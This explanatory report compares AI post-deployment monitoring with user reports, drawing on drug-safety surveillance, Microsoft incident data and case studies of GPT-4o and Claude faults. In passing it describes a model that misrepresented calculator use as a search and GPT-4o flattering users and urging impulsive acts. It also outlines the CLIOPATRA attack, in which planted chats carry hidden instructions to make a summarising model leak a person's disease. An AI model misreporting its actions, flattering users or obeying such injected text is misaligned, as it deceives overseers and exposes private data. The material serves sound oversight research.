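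These figures support the claim that reports miss most failures, but they also weaken a simple version of the argument. If the reporting rate were 6%, *q* would be 0.06, and it would take about 333 failures to produce twenty reports, instead of 40,000. Regulators have found many dangerous side effects using systems that miss nearly all cases, because enough people take the drugs to generate some reports, and a modest number can reveal a problem. A chatbot's users are probably much worse reporters than doctors, who have medical training and can examine the patient, but how much worse is unknown.

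Reports are lost at more than one step. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 Finnish health professionals, of whom 38% admitted that they hadn't always reported a suspected reaction. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said they would have done so if they had come across one, which means that they had never recognised a reaction and a simpler form would not have helped them. Recognition is likely to be the bigger obstacle for a chatbot, because people usually ask it questions they don't know the answer to.

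Even an obvious fault may go unreported. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme. Staff treating these patients could not have missed the condition, so the cases must have gone unreported for another reason, perhaps because staff didn't connect the condition with a drug or didn't think reporting it was their job. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The value of 0.04 for the wrong-language fault therefore depends on people complaining about the fault as well as noticing it. A developer can make complaints more likely by making them easy to submit and visibly acting on them.

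Health authorities kept voluntary reports and added active surveillance, in which people look for harm instead of waiting to hear about it. In England, researchers identified every patient who had received certain new drugs and sent the prescribing doctors a questionnaire about what had happened to those patients since. In the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses electronic health records, analysts test the data repeatedly as it accumulates. Gailmard and colleagues credit this with making the detection of problems faster and more powerful.

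Reports are still needed. According to *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, many warnings begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important, even though AI and electronic records have given regulators new tools.

### Patterns in the reports themselves

Supporters of monitoring are right that no single user can see a pattern across users, but anyone who collects enough reports can look for one, not just the developer. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination.

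Dai and colleagues compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the people vaccinated. For example, if men aged 18 to 29 received 10% of the vaccinations but account for 30% of the reports, something may be wrong. The test raises an alarm once the excess passes a chosen threshold by more than chance would explain, after allowing for the number of groups and for repeating the check after every report. The researchers ran several versions on the real sequence of reports from early 2021. The alarm for men aged 18 to 29 came after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. Those alarms fell between late February and 20 April.

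That gives some idea of how large *k* can be when the harm is statistical. With the illustrative *q* of 0.0005, it would take 68,000 failures to produce 34 reports and 222,000 to produce 111. Dai and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which disease to look for. In 2021, the first suspicion had come from doctors who published individual cases.

The comparison also needs a denominator, the number of people in each group who received the vaccine. US health authorities publish estimates of this number. For a private chatbot, only the developer and the deployer know how many people asked about children's medicines last week, so outsiders who pool complaints would struggle to tell whether a rise came from a dangerous update or from more people asking.

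If young men reported harm more readily than everyone else, they would be over-represented in the reports without being at greater risk. Dai and colleagues deal with this by setting a limit on the bias. If no group's ratio of reports to actual harm is more than 25% above the average, a group that appears 1.75 times as often as expected must face at least 1.4 times the average risk (1.75 ÷ 1.25). This conclusion depends on the 25% limit, which can't be confirmed from the reports alone.

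### Looking only where someone thought to look

Monitoring also has a weakness, because people have to decide what to measure. If the pharmacy's developer tracks crashes, response times and refusals to answer, all three can look normal while the chatbot gives children adult doses. This is a serious objection to relying on monitoring alone, since users can report problems that engineers didn't think to track.

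*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* gives the example of an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. A hospital system deploys the tool and collects comments from the clinicians who use it. Those reports might show that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The developer has the text of the notes, but the clinician was in the room and knows what the doctor said.

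Developers can monitor in more open-ended ways. The English questionnaires asked about any clinical event, whether or not the doctor suspected the drug, and Anthropic's Clio groups conversations without a fixed list of problems. But a cluster of conversations about children's medicines doesn't show which answers were wrong, whereas a report comes from someone who thought something was wrong. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* therefore treats monitoring and reports as sources of different information, and proposes that developers or others collect individual reports and analyse them together.

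Monitoring and user reports are more useful together than the objection suggests. Suppose a pharmacist reports a wrong dose, an error the developer's staff had not thought to look for. If the developer keeps usable logs, it can search them for similar questions, compare the answers from before and after the update, and find out within a day or so whether the error is a fluke. Otherwise it can only file the report with the other complaints and wait for more. In the model, monitoring reduces *k* from twenty to one, which cuts the expected wait for the large service from 40 days to two.

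### Two senses of "necessary"

People who call monitoring necessary may mean that reports can never substitute for it. Or they may be making the weaker claim that monitoring and reports each find failures the other misses, so a developer that drops either one won't learn of some faults.

The strong claim, that monitoring finds malfunctions before users do, is false. Users can find and report glaring malfunctions within hours, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after its release, when users had complained online about its flattery. A researcher can also find a vulnerability such as the leaking prompt before it has left any trace in the logs. The claim is quite plausible if it is restricted to faults that users rarely recognise, or that show only when many conversations are compared. Even then, a patient outsider with enough test queries might find them first.

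The weaker claim, that neither monitoring nor user reports can replace the other, has good support. Most of it comes from medicine, where regulators have had decades to find out whether one method would be enough and still use both. The evidence on AI is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Users approved of conversations that Sharma and colleagues found troubling, and clinicians were able to correct notes that no developer could have checked.

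This argument doesn't show that every developer has to monitor everything. A fault that only monitoring would find may be too trivial to justify reading people's conversations. Stein and Dunlop, who favour monitoring, say that it is no "silver bullet" and mention arguments for restricting the monitoring of use to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. The model leads to a similar distinction. Multiplying *k*/*q* by the harm per failure gives roughly the harm users will suffer before their reports reveal the fault. That harm may be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests film titles, but it almost certainly isn't for one that answers questions about medicines.

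A developer with only a reporting channel can't do this multiplication, because it doesn't know *q*. Ten reports could mean ten failures or 20,000. Pharmaceutical researchers address this problem by using a second source of data. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the reactions reported per 10,000 daily doses sold of two eye medicines with the reactions that an active study found per 10,000 daily doses used. The pharmacy's developer could similarly have pharmacists check a few thousand real answers about doses, then compare the errors they find with the complaints it received. If the pharmacists find a dozen wrong doses and no users have complained, the developer knows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are right.

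## How monitoring finds a malfunction, and where it cannot see

Developers can monitor a system by having pharmacists check a few thousand of its real answers, but this is expensive. They usually start with cheaper checks and reserve human review for whatever those checks flag.

### From a small release to a severity score

A cautious developer first gives an update to a small share of users, often called a *canary* group, and compares their results with everyone else's. If the new version crashes or answers in the wrong language, the developer can see this within hours, while few people are affected. Faults that occur only under unusual conditions are harder to catch this way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, lists canary groups among the company's normal precautions, but those precautions missed three faults. One fault, which sent requests to the wrong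 servers, affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began on 5 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16%. A trial of the original change could not have shown the effect of another change made three weeks later.

Some faults also take time to appear. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a bug into Claude Code, its coding assistant, that affected only sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the program then kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. An afternoon's trial would include few such sessions. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic has since promised a gradual rollout and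 a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

Once the update is running, software records response times, error rates and the computing that each request uses. Engineers can see an outage in these figures almost at once, and sometimes a sign of a fault in the answers. The Claude Code bug also made the service reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. An engineer watching the computing used per request might have had an early clue. A wrong dose would not show up in these figures, because the chatbot takes as long to write it as to write the right one.

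To catch wrong answers, the developer has to check what the system writes, and it can do this by putting the same questions to the live system every day and comparing the scores. Testing the live system matters because the fault may lie in the equipment around the model. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Daily questions about children's paracetamol would expose a fault that made most of those answers wrong, but would miss a fault that affected only a rarer medicine the questions didn't cover.

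Small declines are also hard to see. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its score will typically differ from 80 by about four points by chance, which is enough to hide a three-point drop. In April 2026, after weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic told Claude Code to write shorter replies. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

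Fixed tests use questions that the developer chose. To check real conversations as they happen, developers use *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically review the stored logs. A classifier could stop an answer that contains another customer's prescription number, because those numbers have a recognisable format. But a classifier built to find abuse or dangerous instructions will let through a polite answer that gives the wrong number of millilitres.

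Stored logs allow slower and more expensive analysis. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood got worse. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for code to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and the code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became apparent only when the user complained of losing everything. In another, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same question, which would have been fine to ask once, instead of getting on with the task.

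Sheahan's method can reveal errors that a distressed user hasn't noticed, but it would probably miss a case where a parent thanks the chatbot for a wrong dose, as would the search for annoyed replies at Google.

Developers can also use stored conversations to examine the next model before its release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers removed the old model's last reply from past conversations and had the new model write a replacement. They used about 1.3 million conversations, and their forecasts of how often various kinds of bad behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. The replays would also have exposed a new fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Replays can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

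People then review what the software flags. A pharmacist can see that a dose would suit an adult but not the four-year-old the parent mentioned three messages earlier. She can also dismiss an alert about a dose that looks odd but is correct. However, she can't catch errors in conversations she never sees, and she may approve a wrong answer on a subject outside her field.

Someone also has to decide how serious each problem is. OpenAI's AI judges score it from 0 to 7, and Sheahan found that more capable models gave scores closer to those of human experts. With these scores, a developer can deal with a possible overdose before a hundred complaints about tone. Scoring works badly for harm that shows only across many conversations, such as worse advice to women than to men, because each answer may deserve only a 1, and even a large number of answers with that score is unlikely to be investigated.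 Sidhu and colleagues add that AI companies have no standard way of classifying incidents, which makes it hard to compare decisions across companies.

### Six kinds of monitoring

Most of these checks concern the quality of a system's answers, but a system can fail in other ways. Rao and colleagues published their six categories in March 2026, based on 87 papers and three workshops. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and had 33, 26 and 157 attendees. The table illustrates the categories using the pharmacy chatbot as an example.

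| Category | Question | What it might find | Difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | More wrong doses since the update | Few reliable sets of right answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Slow replies from one data centre | Separate components keep separate logs |
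| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of high quality? | Parents who mistake a guess for a pharmacist's advice | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Someone trying variants of the leaking prompt | AI systems may behave deceptively |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Health questions kept longer than the rules allow | Rules change and differ between countries |
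| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Fewer people consulting a pharmacist at all | No settled measures of benefit; some harms are too thinly spread to appear as incidents |

People at the workshops discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

Other gaps affect all six categories. Developers have no trusted standards for monitoring, and one participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". A measure that suits one product may be useless for another. Companies share little information about incidents or the inner workings of their models, and qualified staff are hard to find. Several participants mentioned the cost, and one said that customers must want monitoring before anyone will pay for it. These are the views of workshop participants, and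 two of the workshops were by invitation only. They show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often monitoring fails.

### How many alerts are real

Workshop participants also asked how to balance automated checks with human ones. The answer depends largely on how rare the fault is. In the earlier example of a large service, one in 10,000 of the day's 10 million conversations goes wrong. If the developer samples 1% of the day's conversations for closer analysis, about 10 of the 100,000 sampled will contain the fault. A detector that catches 80% of failures will flag about 8 of those. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 7% of the alerts will be real, because there are so many more harmless conversations than faulty ones that even a 0.1% error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

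The developer can usually make a detector more or less sensitive. The table compares this setting with two hypothetical alternatives, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert.

| Setting | Failures caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% | 2.5 hours |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% | 18 hours |
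| Loose: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches one or two more failures a day but raises the number of full-time reviewers needed from about two to 21. The extra staff may not help much. Sidhu and colleagues warn of *alert fatigue*, and a reviewer who has dismissed ninety-nine false alarms may well dismiss the hundredth alert too.

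The best setting depends on what the alerts are for. A developer that only wants to learn that the fault exists can use the strict setting. Reviewers would expect to see five examples on the first day, with less than a 1% chance of seeing none. Stopping every wrong dose before a parent reads it is much harder, because the developer has to screen all 10 million conversations. At the middle setting, that produces about 10,800 alerts a day, enough work for 225 reviewers, and parents would have to wait for a reviewer to check their answers. The software could withhold flagged answers automatically, but each day it would withhold harmless answers from about 10,000 people and still let 200 wrong doses through.

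A developer could also use fewer reviewers by counting alerts without reading them. With the 1% sample and the middle setting, the update raises the daily count from about 100 to about 108, but chance alone changes it by about ten. After two weeks, the excess would be about 112 alerts, three times the variation expected from chance over that period. If software screens every conversation, the daily count rises from 10,000 to 10,800 and chance changes it by only about 100, so the increase is clear within a day. Real traffic varies more than this because people ask different things at weekends and during flu outbreaks.

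Statisticians call the problem of detecting when a process has changed *change-point detection*. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Each conversation gets a score, and the developer wants an alarm soon after the scores shift, with few false alarms. The shift may come from the model, or from the documents it searches, the tools it uses or a new policy on refusing requests. The developer therefore has to look for the cause after an alarm, and a log of changes helps it decide where to look.

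These figures all depend on the detector missing failures at random. If the detector is itself a language model that makes the same mistake about a medicine as the chatbot, it may catch none of the ten, however well it performs on average. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording both missed failures and false alarms, and resetting the thresholds regularly and after major updates. They also say that rules for reducing the number of alerts must not hide severe or unfamiliar ones. To count the missed failures, somebody has to check a sample of the conversations that the detector did not flag.

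### When nobody knows the right answer

That check is expensive because live conversations don't come with correct answers. Rao and colleagues cite research that found such answers are often late, expensive or never available. Developers therefore look for substitutes.

One way to monitor a deployed system is to score qualities that software can judge without knowing the right answer, such as coherence or stability. These scores can be high even when the answers are wrong. A chatbot that gives the same wrong dose every time would look very stable. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed sessions in which models switched from answering each question afresh to answering with the earlier dialogue included. Accuracy fell, while scores for coherence and stability rose. The paper also tested whether signals available to a deployed system could have given early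 warning, and none passed.

Developers can also look for *drift*, such as a change in the questions coming in, but such a change doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates this with AI models for radio networks. A detector based on the inputs flagged 43% of the data under one harmless condition, but only 13% under a condition that severely degraded the model's performance. A monitor that estimated the model's errors directly did much better. With its results averaged over five batches of data, it detected 96% of the degraded cases and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones. Radio signals are very different from medical advice, but a medical chatbot could have the same problem. A rush of questions about flu would look like drift even if every answer were right.

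A better substitute combines a few human checks with many by another model. Suppose a second model marks 100,000 of the chatbot's answers and judges 2% of them wrong. Pharmacists check 1,000 of the same answers and find 3% wrong, while the model had judged 2.4% of those 1,000 wrong. The developer can add the difference of 0.6 points to the model's 2% and estimate that 2.6% of all the answers are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 paper, tests a method of this kind and finds that more accurate marking models give more precise estimates. The approach suits common errors, because a fault that affects one answer in 10,000 would usually not appear among the 1,000 that the pharmacists check.

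### Conversations and people outside the logs

Some conversations never enter the analysis. Sheahan's judges read only chats whose users let OpenAI use them to improve its models, and users who refuse may differ from those who agree. OpenAI raised a similar concern about WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users chose to share. It might contain too few sensitive conversations and so miss some failures. When OpenAI used WildChat to forecast its models' behaviour, its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private conversations. WildChat is also older, so who chose to share doesn't explain all of the difference. Incomplete data can evidently still be useful, but a parent with a sick child may be especially likely to turn sharing off.

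Other conversations go to companies that did not develop the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who holds which records. OpenAI develops and runs the model behind ChatGPT and makes the application, so it is well placed to see a fault. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it for companies that build applications on it. Those companies have their users' conversations. Microsoft's servers process the conversations too, though its customers often expect it not to read them, and Mistral may see none of them. The pharmacy chain could have a similar arrangement. If it added its own instructions or medicines database, the error might lie there, where the model's developer could not see it.

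The same model can also behave differently on different platforms. The 2025 routing fault affected 16% of requests at its worst, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Someone monitoring only Google's platform would have seen almost no sign of it.

*Open-weight* models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are harder still to monitor. A company that runs one on rented servers has a host that processes the conversations, but if a pharmacist runs one on her own computer, there may be no record that anyone else holds. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people replace the copies they have, so the harm may continue long after detection. The developer depends heavily on its own tests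 and on outsiders' reports. Outsiders' reports should be easier to confirm than those about a hosted service, because a downloaded copy doesn't change unless its owner changes it.

Monitoring is weakest when the harm falls on people who never use the system. One user in Sheahan's data asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The possible victim took no part in the conversation, and the judges flagged it only because the user's pleas looked like distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Similarly, when a recruiter's AI system rejects an applicant because of her name, the log may contain only the system's exchange with a satisfied recruiter.

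Stein and colleagues propose linking different organisations' records of where companies have built in a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. For the dosage error, the developer knows when it released the update, the pharmacy chain knows how many people asked about children's medicines, and a poisons centre knows how many children took too much. Each might dismiss its own figures as normal, but the linked records could show that overdoses among the chain's customers began to rise with the update.

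Companies have little incentive to share such data, so Stein and colleagues want governments to arrange it, starting with requests for basic information such as the number of users, their industries and what they use the application for. They point to transport safety boards, whose monitoring and investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. The proposal has not yet been tested for AI. It also has drawbacks, since usage figures could help a company's competitors and details of misuse could help criminals.

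### Privacy

Linking records also makes the people in them easier to identify, which adds to the privacy objection to monitoring conversations. To find wrong doses, the developer has to keep, and sometimes read, what parents write about their sick children. Nearly all of those parents received a correct answer, and they may not have realised that anyone might read their messages. Developers can reduce the intrusion, but the measures that protect privacy also tend to make malfunctions harder to find.

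Aggregation is the best-known privacy measure. In Anthropic's Clio, one model summarises each conversation and tries to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small. A larger model describes each remaining group, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Anthropic says Clio gives its employees no access to the original conversations. *Clio* (2024) reports that in tests the system recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data.

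*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that got past these protections on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. He plants 49 chats that resemble the target's, bringing the group to the minimum size of 50. Instructions hidden in the planted chats then tell the larger model to reveal the target's details. With Claude models and about 1,000 chats in the system, the stronger version of the attack identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an educated guess. With the most vulnerable of the four model families, a more cautious version gave an answer in 65% of cases, and those answers were almost always right. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease in only 2% of cases.

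The targets were artificial, and Anthropic runs Clio on far more conversations than the test used, so the 39% probably overstates the danger to an ordinary user. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is exploring better filtering and tighter access. Testers in an outside audit it commissioned could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out attackers who plant chats, and that publishing the descriptions gives people a reason to try such an attack.

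Google researchers have built a similar tool with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. For every possible set of results, the tool must satisfy

P(results with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(results without it) + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, including a parent's conversation can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. To achieve this, the software adds random noise when it forms the groups and counts their members, drops those that seem too small, and writes the descriptions from a list of keywords instead of the original text. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to leave out private details. It covers only the published summaries, however, and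 the company still holds the conversations.

Both tools drop small groups, so they can miss a new malfunction, which usually starts small. In the sample of 100,000 conversations, the ten wrong doses would fall well below a minimum of 50. Analysing all 10 million conversations would raise the number of failures to 1,000, but the software groups conversations by subject, so the failures would probably be mixed in with many more correct answers about the same medicines.

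Replacing names with pseudonyms, such as codes, preserves more detail because analysts can still follow one account and see, for example, that a parent asked the same question three times. But the text itself may identify its writer. Annamalai and colleagues told a small Claude model to leave personal information out of its summaries of their artificial medical chats, yet 22% of the summaries included the person's age and 53% included the gender.

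A developer can also ask users for consent. If 60% of the large service's users agree, the developer can still examine about 600 of each day's 1,000 failures, more than enough to find the fault. The greater risk is bias, because people with sensitive questions may refuse more often. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so the parent's consent would not cover the child they are writing about.

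The remaining option is to limit who can see the data. Anthropic (2026) tried this with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong categories, and these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the originals. The groups tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also found the programme slow and demanding to run. Restrictions can also slow down a developer's own engineers, as they did when Anthropic investigated the 2025 faults.

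People who report a bad answer can include the conversation, so that engineers can read it without opening anyone else's. A developer could also run automatic checks on every conversation, keep the text of the flagged ones, and delete the others after a few weeks. It could keep daily error counts for much longer, since a total reveals little about any one person. But if a pharmacist later reports an error that nobody had thought to count, the developer may no longer have the conversations that would show when it began.

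## Evidence on who notices first

The largest published set of records on how a company learns of AI failures comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. Most of the other evidence is accounts developers wrote after customers complained publicly. Microsoft's records mainly concern services that broke down, while the developers' accounts mainly concern answers that got worse. The two sources give quite different impressions of how well monitoring works.

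### Microsoft's incident records

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. An incident is any fault that a person or a monitor logged in Microsoft's tracking system, whether or not it harmed anyone. The researchers compared hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents involving generative AI with the same number from other cloud services. They identified the generative AI incidents by the service concerned or by words such as "GPT" in the incident's title.

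| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

People reported 38.3% of AI incidents, almost three times the share they reported for other services. That figure includes reports from Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so it is not the share that customers noticed first. For example, it includes tickets opened by engineers who saw something odd on a graph while monitoring the system.

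The AI services were also younger. At the time, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and a team is unlikely to have good monitors for a service it hasn't finished building. The monitors were also less varied. Chen and colleagues counted about 26 different monitors for every 100 AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. Engineers had adapted many of them from other kinds of service. One monitor, for example, raised an alert if more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour, so it could detect missing answers but not wrong ones.

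False alarms hardly affect the comparison. When they are excluded, people reported about 39% of the AI incidents and 14% of the others. The false alarms suggest that the AI monitors were immature, since people's reports of AI faults were more reliable than the monitors' alerts.

AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. Engineers dealt with alerts from monitors faster than reports from people, partly because an alert often includes a link to a troubleshooting guide. This difference can't fully explain the longer mitigation time, because AI incidents took longer whether a person or a monitor had reported them.

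The researchers also read engineers' notes on a sample of high-severity AI incidents. In 14.5% of these, the service was running but its output was poor or invalid, or its content filter had failed. Users often reported faults of this kind, which would include the pharmacy chatbot's dosage error.

Newer figures look better for monitoring. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for running AI models. In 115 of them (74%), monitors raised an alert before any customer reported a problem. This definition suits the question better because it compares monitors with customers.

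The rise from 61.7% to 74% doesn't show that monitoring has improved, because the later study covers only serious incidents, nearly all of them breakdowns. About three-quarters produced a general server error, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid output. Even among breakdowns, detection was slower on services with little traffic, which is discouraging for a small pharmacy chain. Together, the two studies suggest that monitors usually catch an outage before customers report it. For answers that are merely worse than they should be, the best evidence comes from individual cases.

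### A flattering ChatGPT, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

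The flattery came from how the model was trained. OpenAI rewards its models for answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, had together weakened the main measure that kept flattery in check.

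Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

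OpenAI's own testers were probably the first to notice something wrong, before the release, although they couldn't say exactly what it was. The users in the trial didn't help identify the problem, since someone choosing between two answers may well prefer the one with the compliment. After the release, the problem was detected quickly. OpenAI's account lists user feedback among the signals its staff were watching, so it doesn't settle whether they first learned of the problem from complaints or from the company's own figures.

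### Faults in Claude's servers, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

One was the routing fault that began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get a series of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, although the repair took longer to reach other companies' platforms.

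On 25 August, a configuration error began putting stray text into some answers. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and code sometimes contained obvious errors. Anthropic undid the configuration change on 2 September.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word) and choosing among the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that the likeliest word was sometimes left out, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the cause, which was that different steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, and removed the workaround. They did not know that it had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest words. The shortcut now sometimes returned completely wrong candidates, depending on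 such things as how many requests the computer was processing together, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change Anthropic had made that day.

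Users noticed first in this case, and told Anthropic weeks before it started to investigate. The delay arose because their reports stood out from ordinary complaints only once there were enough of them (*k* in the earlier model). Even the stray Thai words, which any reader could recognise as a fault, lasted eight days.

### Changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

Six months later, Claude Code users had a similar experience. Anthropic traced their complaints to three changes that were made on different dates and affected different groups of users.

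On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that the model in Claude Code does before answering. At the higher setting, the model had sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting made the model slightly less capable but much faster, which seemed a fair trade-off. Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find and change, but most users didn't change it, and on 7 April the company reversed its decision.

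The software did what Anthropic intended, so this change was arguably not a malfunction. The company had misjudged what its customers wanted. A team that saw from the usage figures that most people kept the new setting might even have wrongly concluded that they were happy with it.

The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning after an idle hour lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later asked Claude to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug with access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6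 didn't.

The instruction to write shorter replies went out on 16 April and limited the model to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic discovered the damage by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a broad set of tests after each removal. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Of the three changes, this was the only one whose effect Anthropic's own tests exposed, and engineers ran those tests because users had complained.

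Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March, but did not publish a full explanation until 23 April. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic disputes that it was less than transparent, and it had told users about the lower reasoning setting when introducing it. Still, people who think a company will blame them for a fault have less reason to report the next one.

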